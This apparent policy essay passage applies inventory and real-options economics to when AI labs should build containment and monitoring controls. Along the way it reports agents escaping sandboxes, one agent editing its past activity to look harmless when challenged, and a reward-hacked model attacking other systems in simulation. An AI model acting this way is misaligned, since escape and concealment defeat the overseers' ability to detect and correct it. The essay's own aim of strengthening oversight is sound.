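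But the same facts make the controls look easy to put in place, so there is little to gain from postponing them. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Those safeguards already existed, but Anthropic had left them off, as is normal in such tests, to measure what the models could do.

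It isn't clear that anyone had decided to wait, either. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Postponing a control makes sense only if somebody is due to review the decision. Otherwise the lab stays exposed and gets none of the benefit of learning more.

OpenAI's escape is a better argument for building controls early than Anthropic's incidents are. Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, treats them as different classes of failure. OpenAI's models defeated a barrier, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection that nobody knew about. Someone could have closed that connection in hours, but building stronger isolation for every job that runs model-written code takes months. A lab that waits for an escape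 before starting has to halt its work for much of that time, as OpenAI did.

Monitoring looks like the worst control to delay. It shortens a, the time before the lab notices, so the lab can halt work sooner and lose that work instead of suffering further harm. In the invented example above, monitoring that cut the delay from three months to a day would have saved about $89 million for a single capability. A lab can more safely postpone some of its other controls if it has good monitoring and a reliable way to stop its agents.

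Verma (2026) makes a similar argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank. Verma says that labs tightened security quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control, which they need in order to contain one, has not kept pace with what the models can do.

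Verma's argument is mostly right, though the September incident is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI's monitors detected the problem quickly but its staff were slow to stop the work. Where a lab has built monitoring for a particular job, detection may no longer be the slowest step. The argument is stronger for jobs that no monitor covers and for agents that hide what they are doing. In AISI's worst case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged it.

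Detection may also be getting harder. An AI monitor relies partly on the reasoning an agent writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Labs that put off monitoring may therefore have to build it for models that are harder to monitor than today's.

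### The problem of hindsight

Every incident in this record involves a control that was missing, incomplete or switched off. The record omits controls that labs built and never needed, as well as those they sensibly decided not to build. Anyone who judges from the incidents alone will therefore conclude that labs should have built every control sooner.

Suppose a lab is considering ten controls that cost $3 million each. Each has an independent 10% chance of being needed, and if the lab waits until a control is needed, it will finish that control late. Building all ten now costs $30 million. Waiting has an expected cost of $23 million, because on average one control will be needed, at $3 million to build and $20 million in halted work. Waiting is the better choice, but there is a 65% chance that at least one control will be late, and the decision will then look negligent.

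The result depends heavily on how quickly the lab notices that it needs a control. If noticing takes three months, each delay costs $110 million, as in the earlier example. The expected cost of waiting then rises to $113 million, and the lab should build all ten controls in advance.

The public record also omits incidents that nobody has found, which biases it in the opposite direction. Anthropic came across its fourth incident while preparing files for someone else. Organisations that search their records carefully will appear to have more incidents than those that don't, so a lab that reports no incidents may not have searched for them.

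An experiment can sometimes show what a precaution prevented. Anthropic had spent the spring removing flawed training tasks, which let a model earn its reward by cheating, and it suspected that this had averted worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of removing such tasks, since it used only flawed tasks, while the spring review flagged a little over 10% of the tasks in Anthropic's normal training.

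## Planning for an uncertain arrival date

A lab never knows in advance when a capability will arrive. At best it has a forecast that spreads the probability over many months, but it has to pick one date for the control to be ready. We assume for now that the lab can't learn more by waiting.

### The best date to be ready

Let a be the cost of each month that the control is early, and b the cost of each month that it is late. (Both are sums of money, whereas a in the earlier formula for lateness was a number of months.) If the control is ready on date R and the capability arrives on date T, the expected cost is

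$$C(R) = a\,E[\max(0,\,T-R)] + b\,E[\max(0,\,R-T)],$$

where E is the average over all the dates on which the capability might arrive.

Now suppose the lab moves R one month later. If the capability still hasn't arrived, the lab saves a, because the control sits idle for one month less. If it has arrived, the lab pays b for another unprotected month. With F(R) as the chance that the capability has arrived by R, each month of delay changes the expected cost by

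$$\frac{dC}{dR} = b\,F(R) - a\,[1-F(R)].$$

While F(R) is small, delay saves money. F(R) never falls as R moves later, so at some point the saving and the extra cost cancel, and after that delay loses money. Setting the expression to zero gives the best readiness date:

$$F(R) = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

This rule comes from the newsvendor problem in inventory theory. A newsvendor must order papers before knowing the day's demand. Unsold papers are wasted, and running out loses sales, so the best order depends on the relative size of those losses and on how likely each level of demand is. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals. In experiments, people tend to order too close to the average demand and to the most recent demand. A lab with the same habits would plan for a date too close to its median estimate and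 give too much weight to the latest model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's forecast is a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a median of 24 months from now and a standard deviation of 10 months, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 14 and 34 months. Each month early costs $1 million and each month late costs $9 million. Then a/(a+b) is one tenth, and the control should be ready at the 10th percentile of the forecast, which on a normal curve is 1.28 standard deviations before the median:

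$$R = 24 - 1.28 \times 10 \approx 11.2 \text{ months}.$$

If the control is the hardware project with an 18-month lead time, the lab should have started it 6.8 months ago.

With a standard deviation of 15 months, the readiness date moves earlier, to about 4.8 months from now, and the lab should have started 13.2 months ago. Greater uncertainty is a reason to start sooner here, because a wider spread makes a very early arrival more likely and being late is worse than being early. People often treat it as a reason to wait. If being early and being late were equally bad, the best date would be the median, however wide the forecast. If being early were worse, the best date would fall after the median, as it might for a control that slows everyone's research and guards against a minor harm.

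| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Percentile to aim for | Ready date, standard deviation 10 | Ready date, standard deviation 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 24 months from now | 24 months from now |
| 3 times | 25th | 17.3 months from now | 13.9 months from now |
| 9 times | 10th | 11.2 months from now | 4.8 months from now |
| 19 times | 5th | 7.6 months from now | 0.7 months ago |

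A lab that has missed the best starting date should start today. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 months in the arrival date, and that being late is nine times as costly as being early, a lab that starts today on a control that takes 18 months to build has a 27% chance of finishing after the capability arrives. Its expected cost is $22.9 million. Starting on the best date would have cut that to $17.5 million, while waiting another six months, so that the control is finished on the median arrival date, would raise it to $39.9 million.

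The lead time is also uncertain, and the defence record suggests that it is usually underestimated. The best start date therefore depends on the spread of T − L. If L has a standard deviation of 6 months, independent of the arrival date, the standard deviation of T − L is √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7 months, and the best start date moves from 6.8 months ago to 8.9 months ago.

Like the earlier formula for lateness, this one assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate. If being late at all also causes a one-off loss of $20 million, the best readiness date moves from 11.2 months to 9.4 months.

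### How well people have forecast AI progress

An error in the median shifts the deadline for the control by the same amount. If the true median is 18 months instead of 24, the control should be ready in 5.2 months instead of 11.2. This matters because forecasters have recently tended to err in one direction.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest behind. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's measure, but models did so in April. Predictions about mathematics were furthest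 off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early.

Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts had outcomes within the stated range, and the other two were much too slow.

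A lab could reasonably respond to these misses by moving its median earlier and widening its range. But the misses all come from the same 18 months, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and many forecasts split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its general index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Forecasters who have since adopted the faster trend may no longer be biased, so a lab that applied the full correction to their new forecasts could set its median too early.

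The trend may also have changed again. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

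Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability will appear once the loss has fallen by another 0.1. That would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. If a forecaster doesn't know which rate will hold, their forecast has two peaks, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 months describes it poorly.

There are decent reasons to doubt that the new rate will last. A forum user, gw, argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast decline is partly catching up. Techkoll also reports that METR sees no matching break in its own general capability index or in Epoch AI's.

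Because being late is nine times as bad as being early, the lab doesn't have to settle this argument. If only the two rates are possible, it should plan for the early date whenever the new rate has more than a 10% chance of lasting. This makes the decision easy if the lab thinks the chance is a third. The rule helps much less if the lab's estimate is near 10%, because the lab should hurry at 12% but could take years at 8%, and nobody can estimate such a chance to within four points.

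Models can also go from failing almost all of a benchmark to solving it in less time than it takes to build a control. The ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Eight months is less than half of an 18-month lead time. In March, a lab had very little basis for predicting whether high scores were eight months or four years away, so a forecast based on a score under 1% should cover a wide range of dates. The 30-point gap between the two setups is a reason to widen that range further, because an ability's arrival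 date depends on the tools around the model as well as on the model.

### Why general progress does not date a dangerous capability

A lab needs to forecast when its agents will be able to do specific things, such as break into a well-defended network. People have predicted such dates less accurately than AI progress in general.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides the best comparison. It covers a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. The table gives the median forecast for each of five tests.

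| Test | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters predicted scores on research problems and mathematics well, but they overestimated bug fixing and underestimated hacking by 20 points. Some had assumed that labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores, so they were partly predicting what companies would disclose. A lab forecasting its own models doesn't have to guess what will be disclosed.

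The same forecasters gave a median 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this alone is little evidence that the forecast was bad. Their reasoning was worse than the number, because many of them had not expected models to give meaningful help to people without expertise, and Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

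General measures leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is not affected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gain that a lab tracking only loss would have missed.

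The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a dangerous ability directly, and it was also surprised by how soon a model broke into its hardest cyber range. The range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences than the range that a model first completed in April, and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs in the first round of testing. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

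AISI didn't say how long it had expected the range to last, so nobody can score its expectation as a forecast. But AISI specializes in exactly this ability, and it still erred in the usual direction. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The developers' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A lab that needs a control only when agents can beat an alert security team could reasonably set a later arrival date than a lab that worries about any hardened network, because the two would be forecasting different events.

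The results also show why a smooth curve can mislead, since the ability arrived with a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 of the runs that finished. A lab may therefore do better to estimate the chance that each of its next few models will have the ability, and plan around when it expects to train them. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, and the next model has a 15% chance of having the ability, the control should be ready for that model.

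Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are even less useful for this purpose. RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report drafted mostly by language models under human direction and checking. They point out that forecasters have no track record on AGI, because it has not arrived, and that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. They have more confidence in the shift toward earlier forecasts and in trends in computing power and investment, but a lab can't use these to determine when its agents will be able to escape a sandbox.

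The RAND report shows how quickly an assessment can age. In early 2026, it described models as having broad knowledge in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity but limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. AISI ran its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that November.

### Whether to plan for the early dates

The ratio of b to a does most of the work in the formula, and setting it at nine to one assumes that lateness is much worse than earliness. People who urge early preparation for powerful AI usually defend that assumption with an argument about unequal costs:

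1. The capability could arrive well before the median forecast.
2. If it does, and the controls aren't ready, the harm could be severe and hard to reverse.
3. If it arrives late, or never, a lab that prepared early has lost comparatively little.
4. The lab should therefore plan for the early dates.

The forecasting record supports the claim about early arrival fairly well, but the claim about severe harm rests mainly on what more capable agents could do, since the known incidents of 2026 did limited damage. Sarma and colleagues, who write mostly for the US government, give examples such as dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards and safety failures in high-stakes settings. They add that such harms are vivid and everyone would see the failure to prepare.

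The weakest step in the argument for preparing early is the claim that little is lost by doing so. Sarma and colleagues note that technical staff, monitoring and the means to evaluate models stay useful even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050. But they also argue that money and people committed to a speculative danger are unavailable for present problems or beneficial uses, and that these losses are easy to overlook because they are spread out and delayed.

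Many of the examples concern regulation, such as compliance costs that favour large companies, and have little bearing on a lab choosing its own controls. Competition for people and computers does apply, since computing power used for monitoring could be used for alignment research instead.

Their most serious objection is that the argument "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending", since anyone can defend one more safeguard by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. The formula has the same weakness. With a standard deviation of 10 months, the readiness date is less than a month away if being late is 99 times as bad as being early, and almost seven months ago if it is 999 times as bad. Someone who wants a particular control built immediately can always justify that by choosing a large enough b.

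Being late may still be costly, but the objection shows that a large potential loss can't by itself settle how much to spend, partly because the formula only covers when to build a control and assumes that the control is worth building. A limited budget helps because a lab then has to compare controls with each other, and the same potential loss counts on both sides. Suppose a lab fears a $10 billion loss. One control would cut the chance of it by one percentage point and take 200 engineer-months, and another would cut it by a tenth of a point and take 10. The larger control avoids $100 million of expected loss, or $0.5 million per engineer-month. The smaller one avoids $10 million, or $1 million per engineer-month, so the lab should build it first. It should stop adding controls when the next one would avoid less expected loss than it costs. The inputs are guesses, but writing them down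 lets people at the lab debate them, which is harder to do with a general appeal to catastrophe.

Sarma and colleagues recommend separating investments that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on a particular one. For a frontier lab, they put safety research and the capacity to evaluate models in the first group. Aggressive near-term safety requirements depend on short timelines, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers depends on long ones. They want decision-makers to state these dependencies openly and reconsider them as evidence comes in.

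An investment that is useful on any timeline has a small value of a in the formula. Monitoring that also catches ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, pays back part of its cost before any dangerous capability exists. If that cuts the net cost of being early from $1 million a month to $100,000, while being late still costs $9 million a month, the lab should aim for roughly the 1st percentile of its forecast, which is about one month from now instead of 11.2 months. A separate cluster built to hold one especially dangerous kind of model has little use until such a model exists, so its value of a stays high and its timing depends much more on the forecast.

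The distinction sorts the easy cases well but doesn't settle the expensive, slow ones. For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, so they largely accept the argument that being late is worse than being early. They also advise planners to base security measures on capabilities that models have demonstrated. A lab can follow both pieces of advice for a control that takes a week to put in place, but not for one that takes 18 months.

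## Sunk costs and the value of waiting

A lab learns something from every new model it tests, but the formula for the readiness date assumes that it learns nothing while it waits. Testing may show that a dangerous capability is much closer, or much further off, than it seemed. That knowledge can't save the lab any money if it has already paid for the control and can't get the money back.

### What a lab can't get back

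A sunk cost (K) is spending on a control that the lab can't recover if it turns out not to need the control. A fixed cost, by contrast, stays the same however much work the control has to do. The salaries of a team that answers alarms are fixed because they are the same in quiet and busy months, but next month's salaries aren't sunk, since the lab can move the team to other work. The cost of electricity for monitoring rises with the number of agents, so it isn't fixed, but the lab can't recover that money once it has used the electricity.

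A lab should weigh a cost only before it spends the money. Counting it afterwards is the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose a lab has spent $8 million on a secure cluster, needs another $4 million to finish it, and now expects it to prevent only $3 million of losses. The lab should stop and write off the $8 million. If the cluster would prevent $5 million of losses, the lab should finish it, even though a $12 million project would not have been worth starting for that benefit.

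Spending is usually sunk because what it buys has only one use. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant. The owner can sell it to another steel company, but is most likely to want to sell when demand for steel has fallen and other steel companies don't want it either. Office equipment and computers have many uses but still resell for well below their purchase price, even when new. The cost of hiring and training people is also partly sunk.

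The table applies this to containment controls. The entries are rough judgements.

| What the lab pays for | What it can get back if it doesn't need the control |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI chips for monitoring | Most of the value, by using them for research |
| Specialised security hardware | Little, since only a few organisations want it |
| A secure building | Some, as ordinary office or computing space |
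| Engineers' time | None of the time, though some code and skills are reusable |
| Slower research | Nothing |

Specialised security hardware, like a steel plant, has a low resale price just when its owner wants to sell. If a lab learns that dangerous agents are still a decade away, every other lab will have learned it too and will have less reason to buy the hardware. Ordinary AI chips don't have this problem as long as labs are short of computing power.

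### Build now, or wait a year

Suppose a control costs 10, in millions of dollars, all of it sunk. There is a 50% chance that the dangerous capability will have arrived a year from now. If it has, the control averts a loss of 30. If it hasn't, assume for the moment that it never will. Building now is worth

$$0.5 \times 30 - 10 = 5.$$

That is positive, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours building. But suppose the lab can put the control in place instantly. It can then wait a year, see whether the capability has arrived, and pay only if it has:

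$$0.5 \times (30 - 10) = 10.$$

Waiting is worth twice as much as building now. The difference of 5 is the option value of waiting, and it comes entirely from the half of cases in which the lab avoids spending 10 on a useless control.

Now let the control take a year to build. If the lab starts today, the control is ready when the capability arrives. If it waits until it knows, it is unprotected for a year, and 20 of the loss of 30 falls in that year. Waiting is then worth

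$$0.5 \times (30 - 20 - 10) = 0,$$

while building now is still worth 5. Nothing about the danger or the price has changed, but the lead time has reversed the decision.

In general, let p be the chance that the capability arrives, H the whole loss and D the part of it that falls in the unprotected period. Building now is worth pH − K and waiting is worth p(H − D − K). Subtracting one from the other gives a simple rule. The lab should build now if

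$$p\,D > (1-p)\,K.$$

In the example, the comparison is 10 against 5. The rule assumes that the control is still worth building after the capability has arrived, meaning H − D is at least K. If H − D is less than K, a lab that waits will never build the control, so it should build now whenever pH exceeds K.

The rule also gives a break-even probability of K/(K + D), which has the same form as the readiness-date formula. If K is 10 and D is 20, the lab should build now when it thinks the chance of arrival is above one third.

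K includes only the cost that the lab couldn't recover by selling or reusing part of the control. If the lab could recover 6 of the 10, K falls to 4. With instant building, waiting then beats building immediately by only 2. With the one-year lead time, the break-even probability falls from one third to one sixth. If the lab could recover the full cost, waiting would gain it nothing, so it should build now if there is any chance of harm in the unprotected period.

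D depends mostly on how long the control takes to build and how soon the lab notices the need for it. The next table uses the figures from the earlier invented example, in which unprotected work causes $30 million of expected harm a month and halted work costs $10 million a month. Every control has a sunk cost of $10 million, and the lab halts the work as soon as it notices the danger.

| Lead time | Build now if the chance of arrival exceeds (lab notices at once) | Build now if the chance of arrival exceeds (lab takes 3 months to notice) |
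|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 81% | 10% |
| 2 months | 33% | 8% |
| 9 months | 10% | 5% |
| 18 months | 5% | 4% |

A lab can safely put off a control that takes a week to install if it promptly notices when the control is needed. If noticing takes three months, the lab can't safely put off much, because most of the harm happens before it starts to build. The incidents of 2026 include delays of both kinds.

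### How far the benefit must exceed the cost

A lab learns gradually, not all on one day a year from now, and economists have worked out what to do when news keeps arriving. The standard answer comes from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), and the textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) made it widely known. In the model, a firm can pay a sunk cost K at any time for a project worth V. V changes by a random percentage from moment to moment, and the firm watches it and decides when to pay.

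The firm should wait until V reaches a threshold V* that is higher than K:

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,K, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, roughly the size of a typical yearly change in the project's value. The payout rate δ is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up each year it waits, like the rent lost on a building it hasn't built yet.

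If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 0.2, then β is ½ + √(¼ + 2), which is 2, and the threshold is 2K. The firm should therefore wait even if the project is worth 1.9 times its cost. If σ is 0.4, β falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7K.

An urgent control can be worth building before its expected benefit reaches two to four times its cost, because those multiples depend on a payout rate of 4%. For a control, V is the expected loss it would avert, and the payout rate, δ, is the share of that benefit the lab loses with each year of delay. If most of the harm would fall in the next year or two, δ is far higher than 4%.

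| Share of the benefit lost per year of waiting (δ) | Threshold when σ is 0.2 | Threshold when σ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 times cost | 3.7 times cost |
| 8% | 1.4 times cost | 2.3 times cost |
| 50% | 1.04 times cost | 1.17 times cost |
| 100% | 1.02 times cost | 1.08 times cost |

The interest rate is 4% throughout. At 50% a year, waiting has almost no option value, so the ordinary rule of building when benefits exceed costs is nearly right. The formula therefore strongly supports waiting to build controls against distant dangers, but gives very little support for waiting when the danger is near.

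Pindyck's simplest example shows the same trade-off. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which now sells for $100. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build it at once, because the sale it would lose by waiting would be worth more than the chance to avoid building before the price falls.

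### Only one kind of news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived a rule very similar to the one above. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Possible good news doesn't affect the decision, because an investor who has already committed would welcome it. Bernanke called this the bad-news principle in the version published in 1983.

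For a lab, the bad news about its investment is that the capability isn't coming and the control was a waste, which is good news for everyone else. The principle therefore weakens arguments for building early that rest on the size of the possible catastrophe. In the example with instant building, raising the loss from 30 to 300 makes building now worth 140 and waiting worth 145. Waiting is still better by 5, because the lab will avert the whole loss either way.

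A larger potential catastrophe is a reason to build a control now only if some of the harm would occur before a control started later was ready. This partly answers the objection by Sarma and colleagues that a small chance of disaster can justify almost any precaution. Anyone who wants a control immediately has to explain what would go wrong between the capability's arrival and the control's completion. If the control takes only an afternoon to install, they may have no good explanation.

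Bernanke also points out that uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will soon shrink. If a lab expects to learn nothing new in the next year, its uncertainty is no reason to wait that year. He illustrates learning with an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the probability that conditions are favourable. Each new observation adds a marble. If the urn holds one of each colour, one more marble moves the estimate from 50% to 67% or 33%. If it holds 50 of each, one more moves the estimate by only half a percentage point. A lab that has run two relevant tests of a capability therefore has more to gain from waiting for another than a lab that has run a hundred.

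### How well the assumptions fit a lab

The models make several assumptions that hold reasonably well for mines and factories. Containment controls satisfy only some of them.

The argument for waiting applies only if the investor can delay the investment and a large share of its cost is sunk. A lab can usually delay, since it can still build a sandbox next year, although competition with rivals may force it to commit sooner. Rebuilding a research network meets the second condition, but monitoring mostly does not, as the earlier comparison suggested.

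The least realistic assumption in the two-date example is that a capability which hasn't arrived within the year never will. Most people at frontier labs expect dangerous capabilities to arrive eventually, so a lab that builds a control a year too soon has often only paid for it a year early. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the lab will need the control later if the capability doesn't arrive this year, and that paying a year early costs perhaps 1 in interest. The average waste from building too soon is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, instead of 10, and the break-even probability drops from 33% to 12%. This holds only if the control still works when the lab needs it, which is far from certain for software.

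The models also assume that a company gains information just by waiting. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment* criticises the classic models for this, because a company can also reduce its uncertainty by putting some protective measures in place. For a lab, the obvious example is monitoring. Recording what agents try to do on ordinary jobs shows the lab how often they test the limits of their sandbox, which is some of the best evidence about whether it needs stronger barriers. A lab that postpones monitoring until it has more information will probably miss this evidence while it waits.

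In McDonald and Siegel's main model, a project's value changes smoothly, so the firm can see it approach the threshold and invest when it gets there. A dangerous ability can instead arrive with a single new model, as happened on AISI's hardest cyber range, and the benefit of a control may then jump from half the threshold to ten times the threshold. In an earlier version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) did study sudden jumps, but only to zero, as when a competitor's invention makes a product worthless. The chance of such a collapse makes the firm invest sooner, since the opportunity may vanish while it waits. A firm that can build instantly would welcome an upward jump, but a lab that needs 18 months to build a control would be unprotected for that long if it started only after the jump.

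### What a long lead time does to uncertainty

*Investment Lags* (1996), by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, shows that the standard finding that uncertainty delays investment depends largely on assuming an investment starts working the day the firm pays for it. In their model, a firm needs several years to complete a project and can abandon it before the end. Greater uncertainty then has less effect on when the firm invests, and can even make it invest sooner.

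When building takes years, a wider range of possible prices raises the gain from starting early by more than it raises the loss. The magazine CFO gives two reasons, using the example of building houses to sell. If property prices shoot up, only the builders who started years ago have anything to sell. If prices fall, a builder can often limit the loss by shelving or selling a half-finished project. Without a lead time, starting early would bring no such gain, because a builder could wait for high prices and build immediately.

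*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) gives a numerical example of an electricity company that has to meet uncertain demand. Each kilowatt of capacity costs $1,000 to build. A kilowatt of shortage costs $250 a year, a kilowatt of idle capacity costs $100 a year, and demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year. The paper then raises the uncertainty about demand from very low (a standard deviation of 10 megawatts) to high (450 megawatts).

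If a plant takes one year to build, the extra uncertainty makes the company delay construction by about a year, as the standard theory predicts. But if it takes eight years, which is more realistic for a power station, the same uncertainty makes the company start slightly earlier.

The explanation applies quite directly to a lab, where idle capacity is a control with no threat to guard against and a shortage is a period without protection. A company that can build instantly risks only having capacity it doesn't need, since it can fix a shortage the same day, but a company with a lead time also risks being short for years. More uncertainty makes both problems more likely, and their effects on timing roughly cancel.

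Bar-Ilan and colleagues also found that, in a version of the model that ignores interest, there is a critical lead time above which uncertainty has no effect on when the company should build. It is about 0.8 years when a shortage costs 2.5 times as much as idle capacity, 1.7 years when the two cost the same, and 7.2 years when a shortage costs a tenth as much. The worse a shortage is relative to idle capacity, the shorter the lead time at which uncertainty stops being a reason to wait. If being unprotected is much worse than being early, even a control that takes only several months to build may exceed the critical lead time, though nobody has calibrated such a model to a lab.

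Later work has added conditions. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that uncertainty discourages investment when the lead time is short. When the lead time is long, uncertainty encourages investment at low levels but discourages it at high levels. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that the conventional results do not hold if a project is reversible enough or its value grows fast enough. *Urban development with lags* (1996), a study of property development, found that a lead time reduces the deterrent effect of uncertainty but does not always eliminate it.

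The evidence on real companies mostly favours the older theory. CFO describes two studies, one of 672 British manufacturers between 1972 and 1991 and one of 3,965 American firms between 1996 and 2011. Both found that firms invest less when they are more uncertain. In the American study, investment fell by about one percentage point for every ten-point rise in the researchers' measure of uncertainty.

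These studies describe companies' ordinary investments, including much equipment that arrives within weeks and works immediately. They don't show what a company should do about a slow project that protects it from a large loss. They do suggest that a lab's managers, like managers elsewhere, will tend to hold back when the future looks unclear, and that this will do the most harm with the controls that are slowest to put in place.

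### The case for waiting

Researchers have applied real options to ordinary computer security for more than twenty years, and some concluded that companies are right to wait. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn made this argument in 2003, and Gordon summarised it in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2007), his testimony to a committee of the US Congress. Nobody can observe the losses that security spending prevents, and the better the security, the fewer losses a company sees. The largest potential losses, such as departing customers and legal claims, are also the hardest to estimate. A company can therefore do better to use what finance calls an option to defer, holding back some of the spending to see what attacks it actually suffers.

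This policy makes sense for a company that faces dozens of possible attacks and can't afford a defence against each. If it bought every defence in advance, it would buy some it never needed. Many breaches also cost little, and Gordon cites a study in which many had no statistically significant economic effect. A company that waits for a small breach learns something useful at little cost.

A frontier lab is in that position with some of its controls. The unintended actions that Anthropic described in October 2026, such as submitting a form on a real website, mostly did little harm, and the company learned from them which permissions to tighten. It would have been hard to guess all of them in advance. But waiting for a breach works only if the first one is small, so a lab can't rely on it to prevent the theft of its model weights, because the first theft may do all the damage.

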